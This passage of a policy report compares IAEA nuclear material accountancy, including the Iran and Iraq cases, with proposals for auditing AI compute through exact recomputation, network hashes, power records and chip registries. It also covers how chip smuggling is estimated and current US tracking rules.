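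The verifier can repeat the work on different chips. Cankaya wrote software that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chip models on an ordinary processor. In one test, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in part of a small language model. Imitation is slow, but random sampling limits how much work the verifier has to repeat. Repeating 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of what the hypothetical cluster does in a day. If 0.1% of the records were false, those checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya estimates that a few dozen processors could do this work each day.

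These experiments covered inference only. Training also involves a backward pass and sums across many chips, where the order of additions can vary from run to run. Some methods fix the order, and Cankaya cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce. This weakens Shavit's 2023 objection that hardware noise makes exact repetition impossible. However, Cankaya has not yet shown that an outside verifier can reproduce a large training run bit for bit.

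### Work left out of the record

Repeating a computation exactly can give a more precise check than any plutonium assay. Two good laboratories measuring the same plutonium sample will get slightly different answers, so an inspector has to decide whether a difference is too large to be measurement error. When a computation is repeated exactly, a single mismatched bit shows that the declared conditions or output were wrong, or that something malfunctioned.

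Yet repeating declared work doesn't reveal work that the operator left out. In the invented cluster, the auditor could repeat all 183 million chip-hours of declared work perfectly and still have 11 million unexplained. A correct output also doesn't show how long the original chips took to produce it. An operator who declared 60 million chip-hours for a run that took 50 million would pass every repetition. Cankaya's working paper suggests that exact repetition could help, because it can confirm the batch size and how the chips shared the work. An auditor could use these to estimate how busy the chips must have been, but that method is still under development.

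Recording network traffic narrows the gap in a different way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes devices at the data centre's boundary that are meant to stop the operator from sending out the results of hidden work unnoticed. The paper acknowledges that they do not directly prevent the work itself.

To find hidden work directly, an auditor has to sample from the list of chips instead of the operator's record of what the chips did. If a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is missing from the record, 92 reliable checks on randomly chosen chips would probably find it, but perfectly reproducing 10,000 declared outputs would not.

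## Why computation cannot be recounted

When a plutonium plant's books don't balance, inspectors can ask the operator to open the equipment and measure what is inside, as the IAEA did at Tokai. An auditor with 11 million unexplained chip-hours has nothing to open. This is the main argument against using nuclear accountancy as a model for auditing computation:

1. Accountancy works because inspectors can, as a last resort, measure the material again.
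2. Chips use up computing time as they work, and afterwards they look the same whatever they did.
3. An inspection can therefore never close a gap in the records of computation.

The argument that computation cannot be recounted is mostly right, but each step is slightly overstated. Inspectors cannot recount some nuclear quantities either, computation does leave traces, and an auditor can set an upper bound on how much computation took place during a gap without knowing what it was.

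### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Once inspectors have verified a container of plutonium, they try to make sure that nobody can open or move it unnoticed, so that they don't have to measure everything on every visit. The IAEA calls this containment when it relies on physical barriers, such as walls and sealed containers, and surveillance when it relies on watching, usually with cameras. The aim of both is continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken assurance that something already verified has not changed.

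A seal joins the moving parts of an enclosure, such as a lid and a drum, so that nobody can open it without leaving evidence. The simplest seals have no electronics, and inspectors identify them by a number and unique markings. Others contain a battery-powered circuit that monitors a loop of fibre-optic cable and logs every opening and closing. Inspectors also examine the enclosure and how the seal is attached, because a thief could cut through the back of a box and leave the seal untouched.

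Suppose inspectors have verified the store of 1,000 plutonium containers from the sampling example and sealed its only door. If the seal and the walls are intact a year later, they can skip most of the 259 measurements they would otherwise need. A broken seal wouldn't show that anyone had taken plutonium, since the operator may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. According to the IAEA's glossary, such an anomaly is ultimately resolved by verifying the material itself. The inspectors would measure containers again, and it would make little difference whether the seal had been broken for an hour or a year.

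Seals and cameras would track chips as physical objects just as well as they track nuclear material. If the cameras in the hypothetical cluster failed for a week, an auditor could recount the 100,000 chips and confirm that they were all still there, but the count would not show what the chips had computed that week.

Some nuclear material is also very hard to measure again, such as spent fuel that an operator has welded into a storage canister. Where verification is difficult, the IAEA normally uses two containment or surveillance measures together. It also has systems that compare the operator's declarations with sensor data in near real time. These can notify the operator that the two match before the operator takes an irreversible step such as welding the canister. A compute auditor would have to make such comparisons all the time, because computation cannot be measured again after it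 has run.

### What the IAEA lost sight of in Iran

On 13 June 2025, Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for safety. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Until then the IAEA had known Iran's declared uranium stock well. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors had visited the underground enrichment plant at Fordow on 10 June and a pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. The agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June, based on the inspectors' checks, Iran's own figures and the plants' past output. All but 834.4 kg of it was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process as a gas.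 The next table breaks down the hexafluoride. Its last two columns are maximums because the IAEA gives only the upper end of each enrichment range.

| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235 | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg | 264.5 kg | 10.6 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg | 36.8 kg | 1.5 at exactly 20%, 0.5 just below |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 301.2 kg | 4.0 |
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 47.8 kg | 0.6 |

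Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg in the top row. The other 8 kg was an estimate and would contain at most about a fifth of a significant quantity.

A year later, the agency could not give the stock's size, composition or location. The two sides had agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but in November Iran declared the agreement terminated. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) says the agency warned Iran in January 2026 that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and verification stopped once more. Inspectors returned in June, but only to the nuclear power station at Bushehr.

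Little had changed by late 2026. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, when the attacks began. In November 2026, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Bushehr was the only site it had inspected in the previous quarter. Four Western governments told the agency's board that the IAEA had lacked continuity of knowledge over the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

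### What a recount in Iran could still establish

Inspectors could probably account for any Iranian uranium that survived in its containers. Rauf (2025) notes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that the IAEA has an accurate count of tagged storage cylinders from shortly before the attacks, by quantity and enrichment level. The uranium enriched to 60% would fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm across. If inspectors found them all, matched the tags and measured the contents, the long period without monitoring would no longer matter for that material. They would still have to check whether Iran had enriched more uranium in the meantime.

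Uranium that the bombs scattered would be much harder to account for. Olli Heinonen, once the IAEA's top inspector, said in Reuters' *US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites set up "cat-and-mouse" hunt* (2025) that some of it might be inaccessible, spread under the rubble or lost. If inspectors recovered 400 kg of the 440.9 kg, the remaining 40.9 kg would contain up to 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. As Schiff points out in *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* (2026), the IAEA might be unable to verify an Iranian claim that this uranium was buried or destroyed.

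Centrifuges are physical objects that can be counted, but inspectors in Iran don't know how many there should be. In June 2022, Iran removed the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, some of which monitored centrifuge production. The agency has written that it will not be able to restore continuity of knowledge over the production and inventory of centrifuges and their main parts. Schiff cites an estimate that if Iran made 10% more centrifuges from February 2021 to May 2025 than it installed at its declared plants, over 1,300 advanced machines would be unaccounted for, enough for a small secret plant.

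To settle a discrepancy, inspectors need something left to measure and a reliable figure to compare it with. Iran's centrifuges still exist to be measured, but inspectors have no reliable figure for them. A compute auditor has a good figure for the available chip-hours but nothing left to measure.

### Enrichment as a flow

Enrichment is a closer parallel to computation than a plutonium store is. A centrifuge plant has a certain capacity, and any capacity that the operator doesn't use today is lost, just like an idle chip-hour. Engineers measure what the plant does in separative work units, which describe how far it has separated uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium:

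separative work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, leftover uranium (called tails) and feed, and p, t and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. V is zero when the share is one half and rises as the share approaches zero or one.

To produce one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium (27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235) from natural uranium, an operator needs about 6,060 kg of feed and 5,360 separative work units if the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235. This leaves about 6,030 kg of tails.

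Suppose that an enrichment plant could have done 10,000 units of work in a year, but its declared product and tails account for only 9,000. The centrifuges may have been idle or broken for part of the year, or the operator may have used the other 1,000 units to make undeclared material. Inspectors cannot measure the work again to find out, so even in nuclear accountancy a recount is not always possible.

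But the work has to be done on uranium, which remains afterwards. With natural uranium as feed, 1,000 units of work would produce about 5 kg enriched to 90% and leave 1.1 tonnes of tails, and inspectors can look for both. They can also wipe surfaces with clean cloth and analyse the particles they pick up, some only a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which may reveal what the plant has processed in the past.

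The importance of 1,000 missing separative work units depends on what uranium the operator already has. Enriching all 440.9 kg of Iran's 60% uranium to 90%, with tails at 20%, would take only about 560 units and yield about 250 kg, or nine significant quantities.

Training has no equivalent of the feed or tails in uranium enrichment, because it leaves the training data and the chips unchanged. Its product is a file that the operator can copy to another site and then delete. An auditor therefore can't rely on tracking material, as a nuclear inspector can when the work itself is untraceable.

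### Nuclear archaeology

Scientists can sometimes reconstruct a flow that nobody recorded. In nuclear archaeology, they estimate a reactor's past plutonium production from physical evidence. The best-known method uses the large blocks of graphite that some reactors contain, which slow down neutrons and stay in place for most or all of the reactor's life. Graphite contains traces of other elements, including boron. Boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons and turns into other elements, while boron-11 absorbs hardly any.

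Natural boron has about one atom of boron-10 for every four of boron-11. If a sample of the graphite has one for every eight, neutrons have destroyed about half of the boron-10. Analysts can use that share to calculate how many neutrons passed through that part of the reactor. They then combine measurements from several places with a computer model of the reactor to estimate how much plutonium it made. For reactors that ran for a long time, they can use impurities that change more slowly, such as titanium.

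The result is a lifetime total, so it doesn't show when the reactor made the plutonium or where it went. Even a small percentage error can also be a lot of material. Suppose the estimate from the graphite is 1,000 kg, with a standard error of 2%. That is 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities. Such an estimate could reveal a grossly false production history, but not the loss of enough plutonium for one bomb.

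Today's AI chips contain nothing as useful as the boron. Transistors wear slightly with use, but heat and voltage also affect the wear, so it would be at best a crude guide to how long a chip had run and would not distinguish training from inference.

However, engineers could build a substitute into future chips. A tamper-proof counter that added up every operation over a chip's life would give an auditor a lifetime total, much like the graphite, and the signed receipts in the FlexHEG design would give much more detail. So although most existing chips look the same whatever they have done, this is not inherent to computation. The weak point would be the tamper-proofing, since someone may find a way to reset a counter, whereas nobody can discreetly put the boron-10 back into many tonnes of graphite.

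### What computation leaves behind

Computation also leaves traces outside the chips. These traces differ in what they prove and in how easily an operator can lose, copy or fake them.

| Trace | What it can show | How it can mislead or disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Somebody trained this model | The operator can delete them or copy them elsewhere in minutes, and another site may have produced them |
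| Checkpoints, training data and settings | How a run proceeded, if an auditor can repeat parts of it | Developers may delete old checkpoints to save space |
| Outputs, such as answers to users | A model was in use | The text alone doesn't show which chips produced it, or when |
| Power readings | How hard the chips were working, and sometimes whether they were training | Nobody can take a reading afterwards, and the operator can edit its own logs |
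| Network records | When data moved, and how much | Full copies take up a lot of storage, while a hash is no use without the original data |
| Billing and job records | Who used which chips, and for how long | The operator writes them, and may not bill its own projects |

Even if inspectors find an undeclared model, they learn little about how much computation was done, because the model's weights don't show how much text it was trained on. By the usual approximation, training a model with 400 billion parameters would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on one trillion tokens and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 15 trillion. Finding no undeclared model is even weaker evidence, because the operator may have deleted one.

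Traces are more useful to an honest operator who has to explain a gap. Suppose 8 million of the invented cluster's 11 million unexplained chip-hours went to a failed experiment that somebody forgot to declare. If the operator kept the checkpoints and data, the auditor could repeat parts of the run, check that its size was plausible, and reduce the gap to 3 million chip-hours.

Idle chips leave no work to repeat, so the best evidence that they were idle is probably the electricity supplier's records. Suppose each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1,000 watts when working and 200 when idle. In a week, the cluster would use 16.8 gigawatt-hours if it worked throughout and 3.4 if it did nothing. If the supplier recorded 4.0, the chips could have worked at full power for only about 5% of the week, or 0.8 million chip-hours. But an operator could fit in more work by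 running the chips slowly, which takes less energy per operation. And in a treaty between rival states, the supplier might belong to the state under audit.

### How much an unmonitored week could hide

When an auditor has no traces at all, the number of chips and the length of the gap still limit how much computation could have taken place. A week without monitoring at the invented cluster leaves 16.8 million chip-hours unexplained. At 40% utilization,

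16.8 million × 1.44 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is already more than twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and an operator with something to hide might achieve more than 40% utilization. The next table therefore also gives the result at 90%, about the highest utilization that Baker and colleagues mention for any workload. The last row covers a period as long as the one between the first attacks on Iran and the IAEA board's discussion on 19 November 2026.

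| Length of the gap | At 40% utilization | At 90% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 week | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 524 days | 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

If a store of nuclear material goes without cameras or seals for even an hour, the whole stock is in doubt until somebody measures it, however long the gap lasts. A gap in monitoring a data centre puts only the computation done during that time in doubt, and everything the auditor verified earlier remains verified. A short gap is therefore less serious in a data centre than in a nuclear store, but a long one is more serious, because the amount of computation in doubt keeps growing and no recount can reduce it.

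Short gaps also add up. If an auditor wanted to keep the total computation that could be hidden during gaps below 10²⁴ FLOP, the whole cluster could go unmonitored for only about three hours in total, assuming 90% utilization. Independent sensors in each part of the building would help. If the sensors failed for a week in only one of 20 equal halls, at most 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP could go unrecorded, provided the auditor could tell whether anyone had moved extra chips into that hall.

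These limits apply to the amount of computation, not its purpose. Cankaya expects that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to prevent covert AI development. The agreement Cankaya envisions might also ban particular uses of approved models, and the amount of unaccounted-for computation is a poor guide to the harm from such uses.

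### Fixing the record as the work happens

If auditors cannot recount computation later, they have to collect evidence while the computation is running. The network devices that Cankaya proposes would do this by sending hashes of the traffic to the verifier. The operator could not later invent a different history that matches those hashes. If it switched the devices off, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped. To hide anything, the operator would have to make the devices send false hashes that still passed the verifier's checks when it asked for the data.

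A hash can show whether a record has been changed, but the record cannot be recovered from it. If the operator's storage failed, the verifier would know that some traffic had passed on a certain day but could no longer check what it was. The rules would therefore have to set how long the operator must keep the data and treat any loss as a gap in monitoring.

The sensors also need backups. Suppose a single sensor covers the whole cluster and is out of action 1% of the time, or 21.6 hours in 90 days. At 90% utilization, the operator could perform 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those hours. With two sensors that fail independently, both would be out of action for about 13 minutes, enough for 7.0 × 10²² FLOP.

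Failures are often not independent, because the same power cut, software fault or deliberate attack can disable both sensors. In Iran, a single event ended both the inspections and the accounting reports. Cankaya suggests building each network device from several simple ones made by different suppliers, and comparing their hashes. People or cameras would also watch who enters the data centre, the sensors' cabling and the perimeter. Having the sensors measure different things, such as electricity and network traffic, would also make it less likely that one trick could fool them all.

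Containment could help auditors verify that chips are idle, which is otherwise hard to do. If an operator didn't need part of the cluster for a month, an auditor could switch off its power supply and seal the switch. A battery-powered seal would keep logging through a power cut. If the seal recorded no opening and the auditor found no other source of power, the auditor could conclude that those chips had done nothing all month. This is one case where a compute auditor can rely on a seal much as a nuclear inspector does.

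### Who should answer for a gap

Even good sensors will leave gaps, and auditors need a rule for counting them. The obvious rule is to count unmonitored chip-hours as undeclared computation at the highest plausible utilization, unless the operator can show otherwise. A week's gap at the invented cluster would then count as 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If auditors ignored unmonitored hours instead, operators could run computation uncounted whenever the sensors failed, which would give them a reason to let the sensors fail.

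The objection is that this punishes honest failures, since a burst pipe or a software bug could make an operator appear to have broken a treaty. Cankaya calls this a problem of attribution, because a mismatch in the data doesn't show whether cheating or a stray cosmic ray caused it. Monitoring will not deter operators who can explain away every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. An honest operator may also be unable to help. Schiff thinks that even a fully cooperative Iranian government might not be able to reconstruct its own nuclear activity, because the strikes probably destroyed records, attackers have killed key scientists, and secrecy had limited knowledge of the programme to a small group.

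The parties may not even agree on who caused the gap. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would reverse cause and effect and blame the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks. The four Western governments replied that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning and that they had long been ready. Both sides are partly right, since the attacks started the gap and the IAEA withdrew its own inspectors, but Iran suspended cooperation and later ended the Cairo agreement.

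The cluster could have performed 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that week whether a saboteur or a storm disabled the sensors, so the auditor should report that figure in either case. Similarly, the IAEA reports that it cannot rule out diversion in Iran, without claiming that diversion took place. Any penalty, however, should depend on the cause, on whether the operator reported the failure promptly, and on how often it has happened before.

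An agreement could also let an operator avoid the charge by stopping the chips as soon as the monitoring fails and letting the auditor confirm from a sealed switch that they stayed off. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping would cost the operator of the hypothetical cluster $200,000 an hour. The parties would have to agree in advance who pays when the verifier's equipment is at fault, since otherwise a rival could interrupt the cluster's work by supplying unreliable sensors.

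## Facilities and chips that were never declared

A material balance covers only the plants that inspectors know about. If a state builds an undeclared plant and supplies it with unreported uranium, the accounts at every declared plant can still balance.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq accepted safeguards in the early 1970s. IAEA inspectors regularly checked the research reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the agency the right to go anywhere in the country, and within months inspectors uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

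Iraq enriched uranium mainly with calutrons, which separate isotopes using large magnets. The United States had used them during the Second World War and then abandoned them as wasteful, so few analysts were looking for them. Iraq had a calutron plant at Tarmiya and was building another. It was also developing centrifuges and designing a bomb. Much of the uranium for this work had never appeared in Iraq's declarations, so it could not show up as material unaccounted for.

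After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared, safeguarded reactor fuel. The Gulf War stopped the project, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. Accountancy could have caught the diversion, but perhaps not in time, because inspectors visited only about every six months.

### The Additional Protocol and environmental sampling

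In 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared places. It also asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously they could wait until about six months before nuclear material arrived.

A broader review, Programme 93+2, began in 1993 and was meant to take two years. It separated measures the agency could adopt under existing agreements from those that needed new legal powers. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997.

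A state that accepts the protocol must declare its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, every building on its nuclear sites, and any factories that make equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state has not declared. The state may protect commercial secrets during a visit. If it cannot allow access to an undeclared place, it must try to satisfy the agency another way, such as by offering access to a neighboring location.

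Environmental sampling works because nuclear processing sheds tiny particles that are very hard to clean up. In 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. One plutonium isotope decays into americium at a known rate, so inspectors could use the amount of americium in a sample to estimate when the plutonium had been separated. The agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused.

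In 2003, Iran delayed sampling at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, and renovated the building in the meantime. Swipe samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. Iran at first blamed contaminated imported parts, but later admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium.

The IAEA now combines such evidence with satellite images, trade records and the state's own reports to reach an annual conclusion about the state as a whole. It can draw the broader conclusion that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use only for a state with the protocol. For other states, its conclusion can cover only declared material. These conclusions are judgements, and the IAEA does not state the probability that they are wrong.

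A comparable agreement on AI would cover more than data centres. States might also have to declare the factories that make and package AI chips, the suppliers of the specialised memory those chips use, and any very large new power connections.

### A chip ledger from factory to scrap

Chips are the part of the problem closest to nuclear item accounting. A ledger would start at the factory, where each working chip would get a serial number and, ideally, a built-in secret cryptographic key. An inspector could have the chip sign a random message with this key, and the signature would be harder to fake than a sticker. Whenever a chip changed hands, the sender and receiver would each report the transfer so the registry could compare the reports. Inspectors would periodically count the chips at declared sites.

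Suppose a registry covers a stock that grows to five million chips. Nvidia alone had shipped about four million Hopper GPUs and three million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, according to company figures cited by the research group Epoch AI.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 4,000,000 |
| New chips from factories | 1,150,000 |
| Failed and scrapped chips | −150,000 |
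| Book inventory | 5,000,000 |
| Physical count | 4,950,000 |
| Missing | 50,000 |

Only 1% of the chips are missing, but they would make up half of the invented cluster. At 40% utilization, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days, or 1.6 × 10²⁶ in a 90-day balance period. The 90-day total is about three times the smallest hidden run that an auditor could reliably detect at the invented cluster with a 5% shared error. Better meters at the cluster would therefore do little good until somebody found the missing chips.

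The registry would have to account for all but about 7,900 of the five million chips, or 0.16%, to keep the missing ones from performing 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would be about 790 missing chips.

Inspectors need to check the chips recorded as scrap as carefully as they count the chips that remain. If a third of the 150,000 chips recorded as scrap still worked, their owner could put 50,000 chips in a secret data centre without leaving any gap in the ledger. Nuclear operators can misuse waste records in the same way. The IAEA stops tracking discarded material only once it agrees that nobody could practicably recover it. A chip registry could require owners to return dead chips to the manufacturer or destroy them in front of an inspector. A warranty replacement would need two entries, one for the returned chip and one for its replacement.

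### Can anyone build the ledger?

Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow. A handful of companies design the leading AI chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. The chips are also expensive. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 50,000 missing chips would have cost roughly $1.6 billion.

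Establishing the opening stock may be the hardest part, because millions of chips were sold before any registry existed. The IAEA faced a similar problem in 1991, when South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after years of making highly enriched uranium outside safeguards. Inspectors had to review years of the plants' operating records to judge whether South Africa's initial declaration was complete. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, though nobody has tried this on such a scale.

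Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that a chip may go from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching its user. Each sale gives smugglers an opportunity. A registry that covered only American designs would also not include the chips China makes itself.

A dispute over Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, shows what a gap in such a ledger might look like. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers equivalent to only about 86,000, roughly 50,000 fewer. As with a large quantity of nuclear material unaccounted for (MUF), the gap doesn't prove that anyone diverted the chips, and nobody has proved diversion in court.

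### Estimates of smuggled chips

Since 2022, the United States has banned exports of its most advanced AI chips to China. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known smuggling cases to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives two separate estimates, in H100-equivalents, for 2024 and 2025 combined. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

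The first estimate starts from chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. Nearly 90% come from two cases, Megaspeed and the alleged Super Micro scheme. Epoch AI discounted this total for allegations that might be wrong, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

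The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling banned chips is legal, so sellers are fairly easy to find. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sold (roughly 200 to 12,000 a year), then added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. This gave a median of about 700,000. The next table compares the combined estimate with two others, using figures from Epoch AI's comparison. One of the two is by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, who extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Brackets show 90% ranges.

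| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Zakaria | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates agree reasonably well, but they aren't independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its market model from CNAS.

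Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed a rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators have correctly identified 200,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and two million at 10%. Combining the two methods narrowed the range, perhaps by too much, since both draw on some of the same cases.

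Trade statistics offer another check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nuclear accountants would call the $3.2 billion gap a shipper/receiver difference. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with smuggling, but countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

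Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so a registry with only 1% of chips unaccounted for would be a considerable improvement. The smuggled chips would have more than six times the computing power of the invented cluster, although they are probably spread among many owners.

### Tracking rules as of December 2026

No US law yet requires AI chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December, but Congress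 has not passed the defence bill.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

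On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia is imposing this condition as a seller, and a government regulator may or may not find it sufficient.

Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and several ways for a chip to report its location. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and locating chips by timing their replies to trusted servers met all four criteria. Inventory software was not secure enough, so if the final law accepted it, owners might be able to comply using records they could falsify.

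The timing method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in mainland China. Light travels 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to go both ways, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A slow answer proves little, because a bad connection has the same effect as a long distance. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could also use a computer near the server to answer in its place. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes this kind of location check as feasible and fairly cheap to add through software, and suggests combining it with a central chip registry. CSET simulated more than ten million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. But inspectors would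 still need to visit when a chip stopped answering, since it might be broken, switched off or in another country.

Location tracking also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre without anyone moving them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, mostly from domestic companies and remote rentals. Until recently, US rules generally allowed such rentals. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also extends licence requirements for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many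 US-owned buyers.

### Looking for hidden sites

If 50,000 chips were missing, an auditor would want to know whether someone had assembled them in a secret data centre. Such a site would be much easier to notice than a small enrichment plant while it was running, but much harder to investigate once it had shut down.

Modern centrifuges use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit. Producing one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium in a year takes about 5,360 units, so the centrifuges would draw about 30 kilowatts on average. At 1,000 watts per chip, including cooling, 50,000 AI chips would draw 50 megawatts, more than 1,600 times as much.

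| Trace | Small secret enrichment plant | Secret data centre with 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 30 kilowatts | About 50 megawatts |
| Heat | Little | Nearly all 50 megawatts has to leave through the cooling system |
| Construction | Possibly one ordinary-looking or underground hall | Large power connections and cooling equipment |
| Purchasing | Special metals, carbon fibre, centrifuge parts | Chips, servers, network equipment, transformers |
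| Particles | Uranium that swipes may detect years later | None that reveal computation |

Power use and heat can show inspectors where to look, but not what a building contains, because factories and legitimate data centres use just as much electricity. A state could hide the chips at a smelter with its own power station, or divide them among 50 buildings that each draw one megawatt. Training across many sites is less efficient, but Scher and Thiergart expect the methods for doing it to improve. This is another reason they prefer to track the chips.

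Purchasing records may reveal more, since buyers leave them in several countries. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reached users in China, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutions. A state running a secret military project would presumably publish less about its purchases.

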